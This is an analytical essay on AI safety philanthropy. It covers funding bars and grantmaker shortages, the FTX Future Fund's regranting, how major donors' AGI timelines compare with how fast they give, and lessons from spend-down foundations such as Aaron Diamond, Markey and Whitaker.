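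Todd stopped using the term a few months later. In *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, written the following year, he explained that there is no correct amount of funding, since extra money is always useful but does less good as the total grows. He preferred to talk about the funding bar, which is how much good the weakest grant worth making does per dollar. He guessed that the bar for longtermist grants was 10 units in 2015, 2 at the height of the boom and 3 after technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell. The funding bar is a better way to think about timing, but the shortage of people remains, and grantmakers would see an overhang as a falling bar, like the four-fifths drop over six years in Todd's estimates.

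### The Future Fund

FTX's founders tried to fix the problem by giving money away much faster. The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with a team of four, according to its announcement, *Announcing the Future Fund*. One of them was MacAskill, who now argues for saving. The team planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year, The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* reported.

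By late June they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which about $20 million went to AI. The FTX Future Fund (2022) described three ways of finding them:

| Method | Grants | Amount | What the staff thought of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open call for applications | 69 of more than 1,700 | $26M | Took about twice as long as they had hoped |
| Regranting, in which outsiders recommend grants from a budget | 168 | $31M | The one they were most excited about |
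| Grants the staff found themselves | 25 | $73M | Good, but hard to expand much |

More than 100 regrantors had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. One approval took less than 24 hours, which let a law student turn down a law firm job to work on biosecurity. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

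Most of the speed came from making large grants. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million of the total, while the 119 smallest came to $2 million.

The Future Fund had also hoped to attract technology founders from outside the field and to find projects that could grow very large. Both efforts went worse than expected. Most of the promising applicants already worked on these problems or belonged to the effective altruism community. Some people asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, but the staff wanted projects that would start small and expand if they worked. A commenter pointed out that applicants had only three weeks, which is very little time for someone with a full-time job to plan a new organization. The open call is therefore weak evidence that such founders don't exist, though it is better evidence that a funder can't find them in three weeks.

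FTX collapsed that November, before anyone could see what most of the grants would achieve. The staff wrote in their resignation letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). Any group that had hired people because it was promised a grant had to look for money elsewhere.

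### Short of money and short of staff

By 2023 people were again complaining that AI safety lacked money. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in July that after years of having too few projects to fund, grantmakers had run short of money within a month or two. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a survey from that autumn, collected similar reports. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to researchers, expected to be $450,000 short each month. Five new grantmaking groups had started, but the four for which the survey found budgets had committed less than $10 million in total.

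Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but too few staff to spend it. Cotra said in September 2023 that all its AI teams were quite understaffed and couldn't evaluate every plausible grant. She was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. One reader argued that spending at most $150 million a year on AI risk was far too conservative when many well-informed people expected AGI within ten years. Open Philanthropy replied that the main reason it didn't spend faster was "lack of staff capacity". The reply covered only the pace of AI spending, and it came after staff had raised the funding bar for all longtermist grants.

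Both complaints can be true because some organizations could not draw on all of the field's money. Todd, who helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding but had stopped supporting several kinds of work. He guessed that many organizations doing that work could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and had to be 1.5 to three times as good to get funded. The round he worked on gave out $19 million, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, and still left funding gaps.

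### The grantmaker shortage of 2026

In May 2026 Muehlhauser made the strongest public case that a lack of grantmakers was holding the field back. He estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would move more than $30 million, and plausibly more than $100 million, in the first year. Without the hire, that money would usually sit unspent for another year. The organization often hired fewer grantmakers in a round than it had planned.

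The $30 million figure is believable as an average. Manifund estimates that about 30 of Coefficient Giving's roughly 70 grant staff work on AI safety, and $1 billion divided by 30 is $33 million per person. One more person could add less than that, because colleagues would have made some of the same grants.

A year's delay wastes only part of the $30 million. If the median wait for AGI is five years, there is about a 13% chance that it arrives within the year. Money that earns 5% and has an 87% chance of still being useful is worth about $27.4 million, so the delay costs roughly $2.6 million, far more than a grantmaker's salary. The loss is larger if the benefits of early grants grow over time, and much larger if the staff never catch up and the money is unspent when AGI arrives.

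The blogger Scott Alexander doubted the claim. He named five organizations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people (sometimes including him) for a month or two to look into applicants, then moves millions of dollars on their advice. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this works, and said the fund should stop if it does more harm than good. He couldn't see how the fund could be doing good work while Coefficient Giving begged for grantmakers and these groups still lacked money.

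Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good one might still have a funding gap. They don't all point to a shortage of grantmakers:

| Why a good group may lack money | Would another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving help? |
| --- | --- |
| It wants other funders, whose money is scarcer | No |
| It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear the funding bar | No, unless the bar is wrong |
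| It recently found a use for more money, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months | Yes |
| It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion | Yes |

He added that, as far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses among people who apply. The new hires on his team would spend most of their time on planning and on "active grantmaking", the slower work of recruiting founders for organizations the field lacks.

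This answers Alexander's puzzle in principle, because a few part-time evaluators can do useful work on existing applicants while a larger funder lacks the staff to create new ones. But nobody said how many groups fell into each category, so it's unclear from the exchange how much of the unspent money would be granted if there were more grantmakers. As an inexpensive improvement, one commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it had passed over each applicant. Another noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded nearly all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year, though perhaps with less money than he had in mind.

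Marcus Abramovitch, a grantmaker for Manifund, questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that AI safety had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organization has ten people, each grantmaker would cover about three organizations, which didn't sound to him like an impossible workload. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that much of the job was to bring new people into the field. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and argued that if there is more money than good work to fund, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

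Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because it had too few applications for the job, but it eventually received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Muehlhauser said that it doesn't hire below a high bar, partly because managers have little time to supervise new staff. He also said that recent graduates had moved large sums within 18 months of joining. This suggests a shortage of people Coefficient Giving is willing to hire and able to manage. Outsiders can't tell whether its standards are too high without knowing how the rejected candidates would have done.

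### When money outruns capacity

The gap between the money available for AI safety and what the field can use could soon become much wider. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models what the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders may give. In its base case, $6.84 billion is available for AI safety in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it responsibly. Capacity doesn't catch up until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has gone unused. For a funder who expects AGI in the early 2030s, most of that capacity would arrive too late.

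The scenario's estimate of capacity already looks doubtful, however. It starts from $220 million in 2025, little more than half of what Manifund lists for Coefficient Giving alone. Funders also expect to give more in 2026 than the field could absorb in 2028 under the scenario. Either AI safety can use more money than Chuzeville assumed, or funders have already begun to give more than it can use well.

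A funder with more money than its best grants can use can move further down its list, but how much less effective those grants are depends on the field. A contributor to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively on global health. Many health programs can buy more of the same vaccine or bed net, but AI safety has few products like that.

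Extra money can also raise pay. If a field's budget doubles while its workforce grows by 20%, spending per person rises by two-thirds. During the boom that ended in 2022, effective altruists moved from frugality toward ambition, and *The 3rd wave of EA is coming* mentions calls for higher salaries and very large projects. Higher pay is useful if it persuades a researcher to leave an AI company, but it does little for the field if it goes to people who would have done the same work anyway.

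The third effect is less scrutiny. A reader asked why funders didn't relax their standards of investigation instead of hiring. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, replied in June that as far as he could tell they were already doing so.

Timelines help to decide whether a grantmaker should spend less time on each grant in order to give away more money. Suppose a grantmaker has 40 weeks and makes grants of $1.5 million. At two weeks per grant, they give away $30 million and do 10 units of good per million, or 300 in all. At one week per grant, they give away $60 million but do only 7 units per million, or 420 in all. The slower approach leaves $30 million unspent, so it is better if that money will later do more than 4 units per million. If the money would do 6 units per million before AGI arrives and none afterwards, the slower approach is better as long as the chance that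 AGI comes before the money is spent is below one in three.

Some bad grants do harm, but the example treats them all as merely weak. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post said Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight. People disagree about that grant, but it shows why a funder might quickly renew a grant to a familiar research group and still take longer to decide on one to an AI company.

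### Raising the limit

The quickest way to spend more with the same staff is to make larger grants, as the Future Fund did and Coefficient Giving now does. Investigating a $20 million grant doesn't take 20 times as long as investigating a $1 million one. But this only works if an organization can already use $20 million, and it makes the field depend more on a few groups and on the judgment of whoever chose them.

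Funders can also rely on other people's judgment. Manifund has run a regranting program for AI safety since 2023 and argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because they know of projects the professional has never heard of. Its best example is Timaeus, a research group that got its initial funding of $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's record $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that its early stake is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regranting has cost so far.

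That calculation measures success by how much another funder was willing to pay, so it shows that the regrantors spotted projects early, not that the research has made AI safer. Manifund was also raising money when it published the calculation. The program is tiny compared with the field's largest funder. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, about as much as Coefficient Giving now expects to spend on AI safety every 18 hours. Regranting helps mainly by starting groups that can take much larger grants a few years later.

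*We need unhobbled donors* urges small donors to back new and risky projects now, because good projects often wait three to six months for a decision from large funders. New large funders may be no quicker, since they have to hire staff and learn the field first. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion but has set no date for spending it.

Starting organizations, as Coefficient Giving is trying to do, is the only one of these methods that directly addresses the lack of projects and people to run them. It is also the slowest and least proven. Muehlhauser reported "strong success so far", often with founders from outside the staff's networks, but gave no figures. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the case for hiring more grantmakers depended mostly on whether active grantmaking works. He expected active grantmaking to be very hard, and wondered whether ordinary programs for bringing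 people into the field would be a better use of the money.

Part of the difficulty is that the best potential founders usually have good jobs already and need some assurance that the money will last before they leave. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that a field with so few funders can't easily provide that assurance. A funder with a short timeline is well placed to give it. If the funder expects AGI in three years, a three-year grant covers most of the period it is worried about and lets the founder spend that time working instead of raising money.

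## What large donors say about timelines and how fast they give

A shortage of people limits how fast anyone can give to AI safety, but donors also choose their own pace. Several have said roughly when they expect very capable AI, or how soon they plan to give their money away. The table lists those statements alongside what they have paid out.

| Donor | When AGI might arrive | Giving horizon | Paid out |
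| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Moskovitz said in 2023 that his timelines had shortened, without naming a year | Their lifetimes | Roughly $800M in 2025, all causes |
| Jaan Tallinn | No year in his giving pledge | A five-year pledge, 2020 to 2024 | $51M in 2024 |
| Vitalik Buterin | Said in January 2025 that AGI could be three years away | None attached to his largest AI gift | About $665M in 2021 |
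| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that "powerful AI" could be one to two years away | 80% of their wealth, no date | No figure announced with the pledge |
| OpenAI Foundation | No year in its March 2026 plan | $25B, no date | $41M in 2025, several hundred million in 2026 |

No row has a firm date in both of the middle columns, so it is hard to accuse anyone of contradicting themselves and hard for grantees to plan.

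### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna are in their early forties, so a plan to give everything away in their lifetimes could run for 40 years. At a 5% return, a level budget over that period would spend 5.8% of the starting capital each year. That is barely faster than the spending rate of a foundation that intends to last forever, and it's compatible with almost any AGI forecast.

In March 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures was already approaching a level of spending consistent with its lifetime goal, so that goal can't explain much of the surge since then.

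Their actual spending rate is hard to work out. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article from a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, implies that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion. On that figure, they gave about 8% in 2025. Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and GiveWell's charities come to more than $2 billion, or over 20%, a rate that would exhaust a fund in five or six years. But some of those commitments cover several years, and other donors pay for part of them. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so the $10 billion figure may be well out of date. For these reasons, the actual rate could easily be 10% rather than 20%.

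In 2024 the couple narrowed what they would fund. Good Ventures stopped funding a handful of smaller areas that together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and said that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. According to people who work in those fields, the areas included wild animal and invertebrate welfare, and research on whether AI systems could have morally important experiences.

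Spending was surging when Moskovitz left these areas, and money was not his reason. He explained in online comments that every area also took up his attention, energy and reputation, and that he had deferred for years on grants he wasn't convinced by. He and Tuna had come to treat their capital as nearly infinite, he wrote, and had assumed their other resources were too. He thought AI safety deserved more of those other resources during this period. A donor can therefore respond to AI by funding fewer areas without spending less. Moskovitz also wanted other funders to take over the areas he had left. Without them, a field that relied on one donor could lose most of its budget in a year when that donor's total giving rose.

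### Tallinn and Buterin

In 2020 Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, promised that each year for five years he would give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. In 2024 that price was about $2,100, which made the minimum $42 million, and he gave $51 million. A rule like this raises the budget when the donor gets richer, but new AGI forecasts don't affect it.

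The pledge ran out just as many forecasts were getting shorter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main channel, expects to give about $35 million in 2026, not counting Moskovitz's contribution, which is the same as the year before. Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, so his fortune has probably grown a great deal since then, and he may be giving away a falling share of it through the fund. But he also gives in other ways, and until November he could not have sold Anthropic shares on a stock exchange. He clearly considers AI urgent. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that in 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.

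Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave the same institute tokens of a joke cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu in 2021. The coin's creators had sent him a huge quantity of them without asking. Nearly four years later, he wrote that AGI could be three years away and superintelligence another three years beyond that. His gift is one of the largest ever made to reduce AI risk, but it followed a windfall and came long before the forecast, so it is poor evidence that short timelines make donors give quickly. The gift also left the institute to decide how quickly to spend the money.

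### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published the most specific expectations of any donor in the table. He writes about "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work on its own for days or weeks. He wrote in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be as little as one to two years away, though it might be much further off.

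He announced the founders' pledge in that second essay. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, quotes his view that wealthy people "have an obligation to help solve this problem." The company repeated the pledge in October in the filing for its stock market listing, but described it as voluntary and revocable. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the timing and the recipients are still open. A founder could therefore give nothing until 2060 without breaking the pledge.

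For now, the founders have a good reason for not having given more. They agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to 365 days after November 18, 2026, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). The restriction could end somewhat sooner, after the company publishes its third-quarter 2027 results. Amodei's "one to two years" runs from January 2027 to January 2028. If the early end of that range is right, powerful AI will arrive before he can sell most of what he has promised to give.

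Each of the seven founders sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing for roughly $280 million, a little over 1% of what they held. Eighty percent of their combined proceeds would be almost $1.6 billion, about as much as all AI safety funders together expect to give in 2026. They may need part of it for tax, and the pledge doesn't say which shares they will give first. One co-founder may soon make a large gift outside AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the co-founder, whom he didn't name, would give to Trump Accounts, a government program of investment accounts for children.

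The seven founders have little need to hold on to their shares to keep control of the company. They will jointly hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a special share, and each keeps a say in how to cast it by retaining 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. They could give away the full 80%, or even 98%, and still run the company together.

The purpose of the founders' pledge matters more. Amodei presented it as a response to "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." If powerful AI causes that concentration, the need will be greatest after the AI arrives, and a founder who expects it in 2027 can sensibly keep the money until then. The same delay would make little sense for money meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Since the founders haven't named recipients, outsiders can't tell how much of the pledge is for each purpose.

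Some of the organizations that AI company founders might most want to fund would turn them down. METR, which tests Anthropic's models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Other groups accept such money but risk looking like the company's lobbyists. A founder who wants independent scrutiny of AI may first have to find an intermediary, which takes time.

Some donors also give late because they are busy. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, told the same publication that many very rich people don't give much "early on" because they have jobs and face too many choices. He thinks the Anthropic founders will follow through eventually. That is a weak assurance when the founders think the world may change completely in two years, though it would satisfy most charities. Their forecast is hard to dismiss as talk, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic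 Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic itself separately commits 5% of its shares to a fund it wholly owns, subject to stockholders' approval. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. After two such increases, the fund could hold 9% of a company worth at least twice as much, so the value of its stake would have roughly quadrupled. This is generous, but shares in a company-owned fund haven't reached any charity, and the board still has to decide when to spend them.

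About half of the company's employees have also made commitments through its matching program, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Their pledges and the matching shares can start to be transferred in spring 2027, months before the founders' restriction is due to end.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. A restructuring that October left it with a stake of about 26% in OpenAI, plus rights to more shares. By the end of the year these were worth $167 billion, which made the foundation the largest US charity by assets, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of that year-end value.

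The OpenAI Foundation had held its stake for only two months, so its later plans are a better guide than the 2025 figure alone. When the restructuring went through, the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, but Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, notes that it gave no time frame. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year (Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to a spokesperson cited in the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), so it kept its promise about four months early. Still, $1 billion is 0.6% of its $167 billion stake, and at that pace the $25 billion would take 25 years.

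OpenAI itself is planning on a shorter horizon than 25 years. At the time of the restructuring, its chief executive, Sam Altman, who also sits on the foundation's board, said the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Critics say that people with such expectations should spend much faster. The 5% payout rule for private foundations doesn't legally apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but the critics treat 5%, or $8.4 billion a year, as a minimum. They argue that if OpenAI keeps growing quickly, the stake will grow by more than 5% a year however much the foundation gives. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, they say, the foundation will be enormously rich and no longer needed. And if the company's value collapses, the foundation will lose whatever it saved.

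One reply to the critics is that grantees might prefer $10,000 in six years to $100 now. The critics answer that the foundation could provide both. If its stake grew 100-fold in six years, from $150 billion to $15 trillion, giving away $20 billion at the end of every year would reduce the final sum by only about 11%. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because each dollar given at the end of the first year would have grown to about $46 by the end of the sixth. The earlier grant would therefore have to do about 46 times as much good per dollar as the later one. It might, if money stops mattering once OpenAI succeeds, but the two sides disagree about whether money will stop mattering then.

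The stronger reply is that nobody can start a foundation and immediately direct $8 billion a year well. Coefficient Giving had a decade of practice before it first passed $1 billion in a single year, in 2025. One defender of the OpenAI Foundation suggested that it aim for 5% by 2028. Even that would require it to increase its giving about eightfold in two years. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are rising sixfold, but from a much smaller base. The OpenAI Foundation is also still building its staff. In March it was looking for an executive director and had just hired Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving.

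The critics respond that the foundation could give through other organizations while it hires. GiveDirectly can hand out billions in cash, and GiveWell's charities could use far more than they get. This is a good answer for a foundation whose mission is to benefit all of humanity, but it does much less for AI safety, because an extra $8 billion a year would overwhelm a field that is already short of people. So the foundation could probably reach 5% soon by giving most of the money to the world's poor, but probably not by spending it on preparing for AGI.

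Its grants so far cover a wide range of causes. Taylor's definition of AI resilience includes children's safety and biosecurity as well as testing AI models. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, an average of about $300,000 each, to explore how AI could help in areas such as social services, the arts and local news. These may be good grants, but a donor could justify them without an AGI forecast.

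Keeping control is no more of an obstacle to selling shares than it is at Anthropic. The foundation appoints OpenAI's board through a special class of shares, so it could sell ordinary shares without losing that power. Finding buyers shouldn't be impossible, since OpenAI's employees have already sold billions of dollars' worth of shares. But a large sale might lower the price, and investors could read it as a loss of confidence. The foundation's directors also run the company's board, so they have to weigh the interests of the foundation's grantees against those of OpenAI's other shareholders.

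### When a gap becomes a contradiction

A donor who says AGI "could be one to two years away" is describing a possibility, not a median forecast. Suppose a donor sees a 30% chance of AGI within two years, with the rest of the probability spread evenly over the following 30. The average wait is then about 12 years, and the logarithmic rule described earlier gives a spending rate of about 8% a year. A donor who talks about 2027 and gives away 8% a year may therefore be consistent, but one who gives away 0.6% needs some further reason.

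Tax law gives American donors a reason to spread out their gifts. They can usually deduct donated shares only up to 30% of a year's income, and can carry the excess forward for five years. At the listing price, the Anthropic founders' pledges average $16 billion each. A founder with $280 million of income from selling shares could deduct about $84 million this year, so giving $16 billion at once would waste almost all of the deduction. But giving the shares away doesn't create a tax bill, and someone who expects the world to be transformed by 2028 shouldn't care much about deductions in 2031.

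Being unable to sell shares explains why a donor gives little now, but not why they have no plan. While waiting for the restriction to end, a donor can still hire grantmakers, choose causes, promise grants for the day the money arrives and make the pledge legally binding. These steps cost little compared with the sums involved and would let a nonprofit start recruiting now. A donor who prefers to wait for better opportunities can say what they are waiting for and roughly when they expect it.

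A donor would be most clearly inconsistent if they had cash, expected AGI within a few years, knew of grants they considered excellent, and still gave as if they had decades, with no plans for using the money after AGI. None of the donors in the table plainly fits that description. The OpenAI Foundation comes closest in how much money it has and how slowly it gives, but Altman's goal is not a forecast by its board, and the other directors may expect AGI much later than he does.

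Amodei's and Altman's giving is currently a poor test of whether they believe their forecasts of near AGI, which also help AI companies attract investors and staff. A founder who privately thinks AGI is decades away might keep their shares out of self-interest, but so might one who is sure it is coming in 2028 and expects the price to soar. The founders' behavior will be more revealing after November 2027, when they should be free to sell and Amodei's one to two years will be nearly up.

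## What foundations that chose to close can teach

None of the largest AI safety donors has named the year its money will run out, though Good Ventures plans to spend down within its founders' lifetimes. Some foundations in other fields have named a year, spent everything and shut down. They weren't trying to act before AGI arrived, but one worked against an epidemic and two tried to strengthen a field of research within about 15 years, so they offer some evidence of what a rich donor can achieve quickly.

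The idea goes back at least to Julius Rosenwald, the head of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, who distrusted permanent endowments. He required his foundation, the Julius Rosenwald Fund, to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. The fund, which helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South, closed in 1948, 16 years after he died in 1932.

### Why most foundations last

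American law doesn't require foundations to close. They must pay out 5% of their assets each year, which a foundation that earns 5% after inflation can do forever. Grants and reasonable running costs both count toward the 5%. A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out the required amount, and owes a tax on any shortfall.

Few foundations spend much faster. Bridgespan (2024), a consultancy for nonprofits, cites a survey in which only 11% of private foundations reported paying out more than 9% of their assets in 2023. A fund that spends 9% of its starting capital a year and earns 5% lasts about 17 years, so nearly nine in ten were on course to last longer than that. The same article gives a median payout of 9% for donor-advised funds, less than half the average that Berger cited, which suggests that payouts vary widely between accounts.

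Donors who choose an end date tend to worry about what happens to institutions. In *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006), Uncas Whitaker's daughter told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that her father, an engineer whose fortune went to biomedical engineering, couldn't stand bureaucracy and didn't want his name on an organization that might drift from his wishes. Chuck Feeney, who founded The Atlantic Philanthropies, said that giving was more fun while he was alive. Of these donors, Atlantic came closest to the argument for spending early on AI safety when it argued that social problems become more entrenched and more expensive to solve if donors wait.

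Some donors think an end date makes grantmakers more careful. In Bridgespan's *Six Pathways to Enduring Results*, a board member of the AVI CHAI Foundation says she tells trustees to act from the first day as if they were closing. But Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the researcher Francie Ostrower surveyed 850 foundations and found it difficult to tell those with an end date from the rest. If so, naming a closing year does little unless the staff work differently because of it.

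The table covers four foundations that closed and one that plans to.

| Foundation | Chose its end date | Closing year | Total giving | How spending changed over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust | 1982 | 1997 | Over $500M | Early peak, then smaller grants |
| Aaron Diamond Foundation | 1984 | 1996 | $220M | Slow start, then a rapid rise |
| Whitaker Foundation | 1991 | 2006 | Just over $800M | About 15 slow years, then about 12 fast ones |
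| The Atlantic Philanthropies | 2002 | 2020 | Over $8B | Steady for a decade, then very large final grants |
| Gates Foundation | 2025 | 2045 | About $200B more planned | Too early to say |

### Aaron Diamond and the AIDS epidemic

In early 1984 Aaron Diamond, a New York property developer, and his wife Irene decided that their foundation should spend everything within ten years of starting work. He died a few weeks later. His lawyer had recorded the limit in a letter written alongside the will, but several board members did not intend to honor it, according to *The Aaron Diamond Foundation* (Nash, 2006). Irene Diamond spent nearly $20 million of her own money on legal fees and settlements to get control of the foundation. It received its first money from the estate in May 1986, and a new board then set December 31, 1996, as the closing date.

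The foundation spent slowly at first. At the beginning of 1987 it had $132 million, enough to spend about $17 million a year for ten years at a 5% return. It paid out $8.9 million that year and did not pass $17 million until 1988, four years after the couple made their decision.

The Diamonds had planned to support medical research in general, and the foundation's early grants went to heart disease and cancer as well as AIDS. Alfred Gellhorn, a medical adviser, persuaded the board that other funders already supported heart disease and cancer research but few supported AIDS research. In October 1987 New York's health commissioner, who had spent almost a year looking for a lead donor, asked the foundation to help create a laboratory for basic research on the virus. The city could offer rent-free space for 20 years and $3.4 million for renovations, and he thought the laboratory would need another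 $5 million to $6 million over its first three or four years.

The Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center opened in 1991, five years before the foundation closed. Its researchers helped develop the drug combinations that turned HIV into a treatable infection, and *Time* named its director, David Ho, Man of the Year in 1996. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Aaron Diamond Foundation Unmasks HIV's Weak Spots* credits the center with research that saved millions of lives. That account is admiring, and drug companies and publicly funded laboratories also did much of the work. Vincent McGee, who ran the foundation, was more modest, telling the news site Noozhawk that research would have come later without large sums of money. The foundation spent about $50 million on AIDS, more than any other private donor in the country at the time.

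The center kept operating after the foundation that had funded it closed. The Gates Foundation gave it $23 million over six years from 2006 and $12.1 million over nearly seven years from 2012. In 2019 it became part of Columbia University's medical school.

Of the four closed foundations, this one came closest to a race against time, and it is encouraging about what a medium-sized donor can do in a neglected field. But four years passed between the commissioner's proposal and the opening. An AI safety group can start much faster because it needs no high-security virus laboratory, but even a two-year delay would be too long for a funder that expects AGI in three years.

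### Markey and what quick grants leave behind

The will of Lucille Markey, who died in July 1982, gave her trustees 15 years to spend her fortune on basic medical research. About three-fifths of it went to 92 large grants for research programs. The trust's staff and advisers reviewed 243 proposals in 1984 and 1985 before the trust made the first of these grants in 1986. In 1988 alone, it awarded $105 million, about a third of the total for these grants. The average grant shrank from $7.6 million in 1986 to $1.2 million in 1995, and many of the last ones ran for three years instead of the usual five.

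The trust kept its staff small and asked for little paperwork. Grantees could carry money over from year to year, and about 30% of them asked for extra time, some for as long as four years. Universities often couldn't offer a job until the money was certain, hiring took a long time, and construction ran late, even though these were elite institutions with proven researchers. A funder in a hurry should expect a gap between the year it announces a grant and the year the work is done.

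At the trustees' request, a committee of the National Academies later tried to find out whether the trust had spent its money well. In the National Research Council's *Funding Biomedical Research Programs* (2006), the committee praises the trust as a model for other limited-life funders, but says it could not adequately assess the scientific quality or impact of the research grants. The trust had required only annual progress reports, which had little uniformity, and grantees had mixed its money with other funds. AI safety funders who now approve grants in days could also find themselves unable to judge what their grants achieved. Agreeing on a few measurements at the start would take much less time than the approval steps they have cut.

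The committee could say more about the 113 young scientists whom the trust supported as Markey Scholars, because it could compare them with candidates the trust had turned down. National Academies' *Outcomes for the Markey Scholars* gives the results, which include the following:

| Outcome | Markey Scholars | Top-ranked candidates not chosen | Other competitive candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
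| Years to tenure | 5.4 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| Median journal articles over 14 years | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Median citations | 2,475 | 1,426 | 980 |
| Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in ten years | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

The scholars did better, but the trustees had picked them because they expected them to. The fairest comparison is with the top-ranked candidates who weren't chosen, and they won about as many NIH grants as the scholars. Two-thirds of these candidates had found support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute or other private foundations, and 90% said a lack of money hadn't cut short their training. One scholar told the interviewers that the people chosen "would have done fine regardless." The award probably let some scholars try riskier research sooner. An AI safety fellowship program faces the same problem when it counts its successful alumni. The committee interviewed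 people 10 to 12 years after they applied, and an AI safety program may have to wait just as long to learn whether its fellowships made a difference.

Nine years after the trust closed, the National Research Council wrote that no other funder of biomedical research had filled the gap.

### Whitaker and the making of a field

The Whitaker Foundation, which began work in 1976 with a $131 million bequest, planned more carefully for who would come after it. Whitaker had suggested that it spend everything within 40 years of his death in 1975. For about 15 years it gave away the usual 5% or so of its assets each year. Biomedical engineering then had low standing in both medicine and engineering, and the NIH and the National Science Foundation were turning down proposals that combined the two. In 1991 the foundation's governing committee decided to put its money into that one field and close in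 2006, nine years earlier than Whitaker had suggested.

The Whitaker Foundation's yearly spending rose from $14 million to between $60 million and $70 million, The Scientist reported in *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*. The foundation funded new departments as well as young researchers, expecting universities to keep the departments going after the grants ended. Universities usually had to add their own money. Boston University, for example, received $14 million in 2001 and added $18 million, according to the university's *A Milestone for Biomedical Engineering*. The money helped pay for a building and 12 new faculty members.

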